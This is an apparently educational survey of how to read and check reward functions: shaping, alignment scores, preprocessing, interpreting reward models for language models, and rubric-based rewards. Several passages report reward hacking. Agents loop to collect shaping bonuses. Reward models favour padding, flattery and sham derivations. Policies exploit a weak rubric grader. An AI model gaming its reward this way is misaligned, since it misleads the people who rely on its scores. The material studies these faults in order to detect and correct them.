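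In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the designer writes the reward as an automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them, and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A program called a model checker then tests requirements such as "once a situation is unsafe, no reward increases". If a requirement fails, the program returns a counterexample before any training starts. The designer still has to think of the requirements and supply the vehicle model.

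### Scoring agreement with human rankings

A single pair of trajectories gives a pass or a fail. To compare two imperfect reward functions, it helps to have a number, and Muslimani and colleagues proposed one in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the reward function and discount factor rank the same items by expected return. The coefficient, a standard measure of rank agreement called Kendall's tau-b, is

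$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where *P* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and *Q* the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a car that can arrive, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. A sensible person would rank these as arrive, parked, gamble, crash. Under the reward function for the 10 km trip with *c* = 20, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, which ranks it above staying parked. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. With *c* = 4, the crash also ranks above staying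 parked, and the coefficient falls to 0.33.

However, every penalty above 95 gets a perfect score on this list, because the gamble amounts to 95 km per collision. A penalty of 100 and a penalty of a million both score 1, although the first accepts ten thousand times as many crashes. Telling them apart would require adding a gamble with a much smaller chance of a crash, and the person would have to judge it reliably.

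Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Neither does the standard form of policy-preserving shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient can also be computed without a "true" reward function. If there is one, the coefficient can measure agreement with that instead of with a person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for reward functions learned by several methods.

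In the Hungry Thirsty study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time from the numbers alone, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient. Their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. This is limited evidence of understanding, since a participant could succeed just by picking the function with the higher coefficient. The "expert" ranking also came from the task's true measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a real expert would make. Adding a plot of where the two rankings differed raised the success rate only to 95%, but most participants liked this version best, and one said it showed which behaviours the reward function favoured.

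The Lunar Lander study that Muslimani and colleagues published in 2026 is a harder test, because participants set the weights themselves. Six more people saw the coefficient as well as the returns, and agents trained on their weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for people who saw only the returns. The standard error was 18 percentage points, about as large as in the other group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was also still slow. People who saw the coefficient made an average of 44 adjustments each, only six fewer than those who didn't. The researchers then developed a smoothed version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, so that nobody has to adjust the weights by hand.

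The number of judgements such a score needs seems to depend on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. The 12 came from agents partly trained on different reward functions to make their behaviour varied, and a full ranking of 12 yields 66 pairs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result in a realistic racing game. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the coefficient was used to choose five for training. An AI model that could watch video then judged the resulting drivers in pairs. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. In a later test, the coefficient predicted these judgements clearly better than chance only with about 100 earlier judgements to draw on. The main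 experiments had collected at most 40, so choosing reward functions by coefficient probably contributed little to their success.

Other automatic checks need no rankings because they assume that certain trajectories are better than others. *PROF* (2025) evaluates a reward function by how often it scores expert demonstrations above other recorded trajectories and noisy copies. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) requires successful trajectories to score higher than failed ones, and skips training if too few do.

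That second system compares average reward per step, because successful trajectories end early and failed ones have longer to collect reward. But agents maximise the return, so averaging can hide a fault that makes an agent avoid its goal. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 steps at an average of 0.9, and fails by hovering near the goal for 100 steps at an average of 0.5. The reward function passes the check, although the return is 50 for hovering and 9 for succeeding.

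## Simplifying a reward function without changing the task

On the wet route, the delivery robot's four steps have rewards of 0, −1, 0 and 10. Suppose a second reward function gives the same steps 1.6, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. With γ = 0.9, and matching rewards for the rest of the building, the two functions rank every policy in the same order, even though the second makes driving onto the wet patch look mildly good and reaching the door look only a little better than setting off.

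Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. Equivalent functions can assign different rewards, so the individual values can be a poor guide to the task. But a reader who knows which changes preserve the ranking can replace a confusing reward function with a simpler equivalent one before trying to understand it.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the task, because it multiplies every return by that number. But adding the same number to every reward can change the task when trajectories have different lengths. For example, with γ = 1, the dry route returns 10 and the wet route returns 9. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step reduces these returns to 2 and 5, so the wet route becomes the better one.

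### Shaping that cancels out

Designers often want to add a bonus for progress so that the agent can start learning before it stumbles on the goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows how this goes wrong for a bicycle on a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Entering the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. Each trip back and forth then adds 1 to the return, so the bicycle maximises its return by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

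Knox's grid agent, which got +1 for each step towards the goal, had the same problem. It also occurred in a real experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded their agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The fix is to subtract the same bonus when the agent moves back that it receives when it moves forward. A move back then has a reward of −1 − 3 = −4, and a round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus. Equivalently, we can assign the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and add the new position's number minus the old one's to the reward for each move.

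Ng, Harada and Russell turned this into a general rule in 1999. Choose any function Φ (phi), the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds to each reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, the discounted sum of these extra terms is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

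Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. The γ in the definition is what makes them match. For a trajectory of *N* steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result as

$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The second designer's strange numbers for the robot came from this formula, with a potential of 2 at the fork that rises by 2 per step and drops to 0 at the door:

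| Step | Original reward | Φ before | Φ after | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the fork | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Onto the wet patch | −1 | 4 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Off the patch | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| To the door | 10 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 2 |

The wet route's new return is 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 1.2 + 0.729 × 2 = 4.39, which is the old 6.39 minus the fork's potential of 2. The dry route starts at the same fork and ends at the same door, so its return also falls by 2, from 4.78 to 2.78. The wet route's return is still higher by 1.61.

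The argument also holds when outcomes are random. The returns of all trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount, so their average does too, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, not just the best policy. Klassen's slides give the proof for Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation shows that each new Q-value is the old one minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action stays the same.

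Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added term will change the best policy under some possible dynamics. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics therefore can't safely add anything else.

### The condition on the last state

One term, γᴺΦ(s_N), remains at the end of the trajectory, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Grześ shows why this is a problem with an example in which an agent can end its task in either of two states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

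The fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the trajectory ends. The final step then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up, as the −8 at the door does in the table. An earlier proposal, also by Grześ, was to leave the last step unshaped, but the potentials one step before the end can cause the same problem.

Training code often cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. The state where that happens also needs a potential of zero, at least for that trajectory, but it can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. The bicycle's goal can have a potential of 9 only because the task has a single ending and no discounting. Subtracting 9 from every potential would make the goal's potential zero without changing any reward.

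### Preprocessing a reward before reading it

If a designer can add a potential to make learning faster, a reader can add one to make reading easier. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed this mainly for reward models, neural networks trained on human judgements to serve as the reward function. The method only needs to evaluate the reward for a given step, so it doesn't matter what is inside the network. It has four parts:

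1. Decide which reward functions count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave allowed any potential-based shaping. Rescaling would have been safe too, but their plots could handle any scale.
2. Choose a cost that is low for readable rewards. For *sparsity*, meaning few rewards that differ from zero, they used the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|), because a plain count of non-zero rewards doesn't suit gradient descent. For *smoothness*, they applied the same two formulas to the change in reward from one step to the next.
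3. Search for the potential with the lowest cost. In a small gridworld this is a table with one number per state, and otherwise it can be a small neural network.
4. Plot the resulting reward function in place of the original.

For the sparsity cost, with *f* standing for either formula, the search is

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)\big]$$

The repaired bicycle reward shows how the choice of cost matters. A reader sees 2 for moving forward and −4 for moving back, and tries to simplify this by taking some amount off each forward move and adding it to each backward one. Leaving the goal step aside, and counting both directions equally, the costs are:

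| Amount moved | Forward | Back | Average of \|r\| | Average of log(1 + \|r\|) | Jump when turning round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 | 3 | 1.35 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |

Minimizing the smoothness cost recovers the original "−1 for every move". The average of |r| is the same for the last three rows, and the logarithmic version is lower for the two in which one direction is free. All four rows describe the same task, and which is simplest is partly a matter of taste. Jenner and Gleave suggest running several costs and showing the user all the results, because each cost captures a property that is sufficient for readability but not necessary. For example, a dense reward can be readable if it has one value in one region and another value everywhere else.

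The sparsity score also depends on which steps are averaged. If the potentials along the robot's wet route are 6.39, 7.1, 9 and 10, with 0 at the door, all four rewards on the route become zero, so the sparsity score is perfect but the plot is blank. In the gridworlds, Jenner and Gleave averaged over every possible move, including wrong turns that this potential would penalise. In their other environment, they averaged over steps from expert runs, the same kind they plotted, so a flexible enough potential could in principle have flattened the plot. They used small networks or linear functions as potentials there.

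### Where it worked, and what was left over

The gridworld tests used a 10 × 10 grid. In one, the true reward was 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave disguised it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The random version was especially confusing, but preprocessing brought all three close to the original. Preprocessing also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal, which is less obvious because that reward isn't sparse.

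Jenner and Gleave also tried Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Disguised versions of the true reward became much simpler, and in the two easiest cases simplification recovered the original exactly, up to a constant. Reward models trained on artificial preference comparisons also became simpler but remained noisy. The improvement was largest when the comparisons came from a shaped reward, which Jenner and Gleave intended to represent people's tendency to reward partial progress.

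Preprocessing failed most clearly on the learned rewards in the gridworlds. Reward models trained on preference comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal square tended to stand out a little more. Models trained on expert demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and no potential could make them match it.

Preprocessing can remove any amount of shaping but nothing else, so if the search works properly, whatever remains is a real difference between the learned reward and the intended one. In the Mountain Car tests, the same method produced clean plots from disguised versions of the true reward, so the noise in the plots of the learned rewards probably came from the models.

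However, a real difference in the reward need not change behaviour. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on a certain step, so that it lands on the wet patch 10% of the time. A penalty of 1 for landing there averages 0.1 per attempt, so replacing it with a penalty of 0.1 for the step, wherever the robot lands, would leave the best policy unchanged. No potential turns one rule into the other in general, but the two are equivalent in this building as long as the chance of slipping stays at 10%. If the cleaners polish the floor and the chance rises to 30%, the first penalty averages 0.3 and the rules are no longer equivalent. Jenner and Gleave point out that allowing changes like this might remove more of the noise, but the simplified reward might then have a different best policy in another environment. A reader who only cares about one building could reasonably accept that.

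### Comparing rewards after removing the shaping

Equivalence also matters when comparing two reward functions to see whether they differ in substance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes how a method called EPIC does this. EPIC converts each function to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions of a reward, then measures how strongly the two standard forms correlate. Two functions that look very different can therefore have a distance of zero. Jenner and Gleave note that such a distance is most useful when one of the functions is known to be correct. Otherwise, it can show that two reward models differ but not which one is correct.

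Designers who are uncertain about a reward can express that uncertainty as a range of possible values. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the range lets each number vary even slightly, it contains shaped versions of the same reward. These versions describe the same task, so some of the apparent uncertainty is only about how to write the task down.

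### Sparse rewards that still teach

Simplifying a reward for a human reader can make it harder for an agent to learn from. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a trade-off between sparseness, used as a proxy for how easy a reward is to interpret, and *informativeness*, which is how quickly the rewards reveal the best action.

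The robot at the fork shows what informativeness measures. With the original reward and γ = 0.9, the wet turn is better by 1.61 over the whole trip. An agent that counts only the first reward after each turn gets 0 for both. If it counts two rewards, it gets −0.9 for the wet turn and 0 for the dry one, so it wrongly prefers the dry turn. The wet turn looks better only once the agent counts four rewards.

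Ng, Harada and Russell suggested in 1999 that the optimal value of each state is a good choice for its potential. These are the same values that zeroed out the wet route earlier. With this potential, every reward on the best route is 0 and the dry turn has an immediate reward of −1.61, so the agent can see the full difference after a single step. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) observes that this is circular, because the designer needs the solution in order to help the agent find it. This potential also spreads rewards over most of the states.

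Devidze and colleagues look for something in between. A teacher who already knows the optimal policies sets a budget for how many states, apart from the goal, may have a reward. For a policy π and a number of steps *h*, let $\delta_h(s,a)$ be the advantage of the policy's action over action *a* when only the rewards up to *h* steps ahead count, and let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be the true advantage under the original reward. One version of their score is

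$$I(R) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\max\big(0,\;\delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big)$$

where *a* runs over the non-optimal actions. The score is zero when the full advantage is visible at every horizon, and negative otherwise. For a fixed set of states, finding the best rewards is a well-behaved optimisation problem, with constraints that keep the new best policies among the original ones. The algorithm chooses the states themselves greedily, adding whichever one improves the score most until it has spent the budget.

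They tested this on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent gets 10 for leaving through the goal corner and nothing otherwise, γ is 0.95, and 10% of moves go astray. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis, reports how many training episodes the agent needed to reach 75% and 95% of the total expected reward:

| Reward function | Cells with a reward | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
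|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Designed, 3 extra cells | 4 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Designed, 5 extra cells | 6 | 280 | 822 |
| Designed, no limit | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with the optimal values | 49 | 5 | 15 |
| Designed, 5 extra cells picked by hand | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Written by hand for the same 5 cells | 6 | never | never |

Rewarding three more cells cuts the training needed to reach 95% by a factor of about 14, but the agent still needs about 100 times as many episodes as with the optimal values. The choice of cells also matters. When the algorithm chose them, it picked doorways between the rooms.

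The handwritten reward in the last row gave +1 for an optimal action in each of the five cells and −1 for any other action there. An agent can collect 1 every two steps by repeatedly stepping through a doorway and back. If every move succeeds, this loop is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3, more than the 10 at the goal, so it looks like the same problem as the circling bicycle.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before reaching a goal on a line. It failed to learn from the original reward but learned well from a sparse, designed one. The designed reward function gave a large reward for picking up the key, which a person could recognise at a glance as a subgoal.

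This guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping. Any policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original, but some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal, and the ranking of the other policies can change. The constraints also depend on the dynamics of one environment, so the designed reward is not guaranteed to describe the right task in another.

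### The same task can train different agents

Equivalence concerns returns, and agents trained on two equivalent reward functions can still behave very differently. Jenner and Gleave list this as a limitation of their method. A simplified reward shows what the agent would ideally do, but what it learns depends on the reward it was trained on.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that an agent that learns with potential Φ makes the same updates as one that learns from the unshaped reward but starts with Φ added to its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates, and a poorly chosen Φ can hinder learning.

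Initial Q-values can greatly affect how well potential-based reward shaping works. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, which should have made learning trivial. With initial Q-values of 0 or 0.01, the agent learned quickly. With initial values of 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. When the initial values are too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can tell which is best. When they are too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so it keeps repeating that action.

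They also added a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts almost every reward by a fixed amount without changing the task. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, just one shift for each set of initial values led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, runs learned either very fast or not at all, even with the recommended shift. That shift gave a large bonus for ending an episode in any way, and some agents kept returning to a place where the time limit had once cut an episode short.

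When a developer finds a more readable version of a reward function, it is safer to train on the original and use the simplified version for reading.

### Whether people find the simpler version easier

None of these results shows that people understand a simplified reward better than the original. Jenner and Gleave judged simplicity from their own plots. Devidze's thesis limits its experiments to reinforcement learning agents and leaves user studies to future work. The study it proposes would test whether people learn a skill faster from interpretable rewards, for example in a surgical simulator, rather than whether they understand the rewards better.

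Sparsity may not be a good proxy for how easy a reward function is to understand. Practitioners misjudged the reward functions in Hungry Thirsty even though each had only four numbers, and making a reward function sparser doesn't help a reader add up rewards over time.

How readable a reward function is also depends on what the reader wants to know. In the four-room grid, the original reward has a single non-zero entry, so a reader can see immediately that the task is to reach the corner, but it gives no hint of the route. The version shaped with the optimal values has rewards all over the grid. In every cell the best action is the one with an expected reward of zero, so a reader can find the route by following those actions. But the 10 at the goal has disappeared, so the reader can no longer see why the agent is going there. By the sparsity measure the original is far more interpretable,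 and it is the better version for checking whether the designer asked for the right thing, but the shaped version is better for predicting the agent's next move.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run, since the correct video in Rani and colleagues' video-picking task is the same under a shaped reward and its preprocessed equivalent. Researchers could repeat the task, giving half of the participants the shaped reward and the other half the preprocessed one.

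## Reading reward models learned from human feedback

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of language models often rely on a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, a neural network, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then use these scores as the reward when training the language model. Each answer counts as one trajectory, usually with a single reward at the end.

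### From comparisons to a score

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to minimise −log of the probability it gives to the choice the person actually made.

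*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores that a reward model called FsfairX gives two answers to the question of what colour red and blue make. One answer says purple and adds a tidy numbered list, and it scores −0.660. The other says the same things in a chatty paragraph and scores −1.797. The difference of 1.137 gives the tidy answer a 76% chance of being preferred. If a person did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.76 ≈ 0.28, and if they preferred the chatty one, the loss is 1.42. A training step would also push the scores about three times as hard in the second case, because the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected.

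Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter here. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability at 76% and doesn't change which policy is best, since every policy gets the same prompts. So −0.660 means nothing without another score for the same prompt to compare it with. The gap of 1.137 gives the 76% probability, but it doesn't show whether the list, the brevity or the lack of chat caused the gap.

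A second pair of responses is more worrying because both are wrong and their scores don't show it. The prompt is to solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, and the right answer is *v* = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral gives 4.812 to a step-by-step solution that ends at *v* = 24, and 2.391 to a bare "*v* = 4".

### Saliency maps and edited images

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues tried to find out what reward networks respond to. They trained each network on images from simple games to reproduce a reward they already knew, so that they could check their conclusions. Their saliency maps show how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, and their occlusion maps show how much the output changes when a patch of the image is blurred. The researchers used both kinds of map to make guesses about what the network was doing, then tested those guesses on images they had edited by hand.

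In one gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block that appears in one of two corners. The network's input is an image of the grid before each move and another after it. It should need the earlier image, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it, but the saliency map showed that the output was sensitive almost entirely to the later one. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was using a shortcut, outputting 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. Tests on edited images supported this. The output was close to 1 when the goal was erased. It was close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, and negative when there were many goals.

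An agent trained on this network would have a reason to destroy the goal if its world contained an object that could do so. But in a world with two goals, agents trained on the network did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though the network's outputs were numerically wrong almost everywhere. The output was roughly 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, so going to a goal was still worthwhile.

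The same thing happened in the Atari game Seaquest. The occlusion maps highlighted the score counter, since the network could predict reward from changes in its digits alone. Hiding the counter made the network's output much noisier, but the learned reward did no worse relative to the true reward. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 41% as much as agents trained on the true reward with the counter visible (712 points against 1,746) and 58% as much with it hidden (540 against 934).

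Saliency and occlusion treat every change in output as important. Doubling all rewards changes every output without changing behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may be a tiny change that alters the best policy. Preprocessing can remove the differences that come from shaping, but a reader still can't tell from a map of sensitive pixels what an agent will do.

### Tracing a score through the network

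Reward models for text are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each word's position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector of numbers. At the end, the reward model takes a weighted sum of the vector at the last word, and that is the score. Since the blocks only ever add to the vector, the score splits into one contribution per block:

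$$r = b + w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big)$$

Here *w* holds the final weights, *b* is a constant, $h_0$ is the vector before the first layer, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP blocks add at layer ℓ. A rescaling step just before the end complicates this slightly. This sum resembles the additive explanations of Q-values that split a choice into named parts, but here the parts are numbered blocks, and nobody knows what most of them represent.

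In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a software library around this equation and tested it on two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers. Stopping the sum partway shows where in the network the gap between two answers' rewards appears. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network, for all four kinds of pair tested. In ArmoRM, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, with much more variation. The last few MLP blocks made the largest contributions in Skywork for nearly every pair.

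It would be natural to conclude that those blocks decide the score. Nadaf checked this by intervention, in a procedure called activation patching. Take one block's output while the network reads the worse answer, paste it in while the network reads the better answer, let the rest of the network run, and see how far the score moves. If contributions measured importance, the blocks that contribute most should also have the largest effects. They didn't:

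| Skywork, one helpfulness pair | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | last MLP, 5.60 | second-last MLP, 1.90 | third-last MLP, 0.91 |
| Effect of swapping the block | first MLP, 30.31 | second MLP, 11.53 | first attention, 6.09 |

Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between a block's contribution and the effect of swapping it averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each average covers only three tests, one pair from each of three categories. Swapping every block takes about half an hour per pair, while computing the contributions takes ten seconds.

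Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths make up for a change to a late block, while nothing can make up for damage to an early one. That can't be right for the last MLP block, because only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after it. Swapping its output should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. A near-zero effect suggests either that the block contributes about the same to both, in which case 5.60 was never a reason for preferring one, or that the swap didn't work as intended. Helpfulness pairs in Skywork differ by 6.4 points on average, so an early-block swap that moves the score by 30 has probably disrupted how the network processes the text rather than transferred a preference. The practical advice still holds: a large contribution is a reason to investigate a block, but it takes an intervention to show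 that the block matters.

The library's other probes are less developed. Its tests for bias towards long, confident or flattering answers use one to three pairs each, which Nadaf says is too few for firm conclusions. Another probe adds a "concept direction" to the running vector and measures how the score changes. In Skywork, a direction for confidence raised the score by 0.77 per unit and a direction for hedging raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near-opposites, so the two directions may mostly reflect something they share.

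### Testing written explanations with edits

A list of blocks is little help in finding out whether a reward model favours padding. RewardExplainer, a language model from He et al., instead reads a prompt and two scored answers and writes short statements of what may have earned the higher score, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

Any language model can write plausible statements like that, so each one must pass two tests. An editing model adds the described feature to the lower-scored answer, changing as little else as possible, and the score should rise. It also removes the feature from the higher-scored answer, and the score should fall. For the equation, adding a step-by-step explanation to the bare "*v* = 4" raised its score by 1.312, and removing the steps from the other answer lowered its score by 3.586. RM-Mistral evidently rewards the appearance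 of a derivation, even when the derivation gives the wrong number.

In training, the explainer first learns to imitate statements that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then writes several candidate statements for each of 4,000 new pairs, and the edits are used to check which candidates pass both tests. A method called direct preference optimisation makes the explainer more likely to write statements like those that pass. Once trained, the explainer needs no edits to produce statements for a new pair.

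He and colleagues then collected three statements for each of 300 unseen pairs and counted how many passed in both directions. The explainer in this table is Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork V2 | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a fixed list | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 32% | 27% | 38% |
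| Explainer after both stages | 48% | 41% | 43% |

The second stage clearly helps, and two larger explainers gave similar results. But with every version, more than half of the statements still failed at least one test. The tests are also lenient, since a change of any size in the right direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the statements would pass both.

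Some passes are also hard to interpret. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed reason was that the better answer responds directly before giving context. To add this to the worse answer, the editor inserted a plain statement that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But the original answer had been muddled on this point, suggesting at one stage that cattle have wings. The edit therefore made the answer more correct as well as more direct, and either change could explain the higher score. The reverse edit is better evidence that directness matters, because the editor only moved the correct statement to the end of the better answer, and the score fell by 1.31.

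The explanations also turned up faults worth fixing. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, He and colleagues kept statements that passed both tests in cases where the model disagreed with people. These boiled down to six habits the model rewards:

- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- widening the scope
- sounding decisive
- quoting precise uncertainties.

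The researchers added such features to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers low. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Most of that gain came from having more data, since the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%. On a second test of bias, the targeted data raised the model's score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%. Skywork V2, which started out stronger, gained about one point on each test.

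Language models did the editing and the grading throughout. Whether a person who reads these statements can predict the next score is untested.

### Rewards made of written criteria

Another option is to make the reward readable from the start. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A language model acting as grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

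$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric below is shortened and shows the weights from their training runs. It is applied to an invented answer that calculates the formula correctly and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

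| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the adjusted dose | 0.7 | half met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met |
| Recognises severe acidosis | 0.3 | met |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | not met |

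A strict grader gives this answer 2.0/5.3 ≈ 0.38. A lenient grader, who accepts half of the fourth criterion as enough, gives it 0.51, which is high for an answer that gives five times the recommended dose. A doctor reading the table could object that the dose should outweigh everything else, which nobody could do by reading the weights of a neural network.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write about 40,000 such rubrics from reference answers, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on them. Compared with a grader that rates each answer from 1 to 10, rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

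The version that performed best was less readable, because the grader is given all the criteria but returns a single overall rating, so no fixed sum connects the criteria to the reward. The weights also seem to have mattered little. In a smaller experiment, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%.

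The HealthBench gain needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main evaluation. A model that had learned to produce answers that grader overrates would look better than it was. This problem mostly doesn't affect the multiple-choice result. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how serious the problem is. They trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models re-mark the answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

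| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

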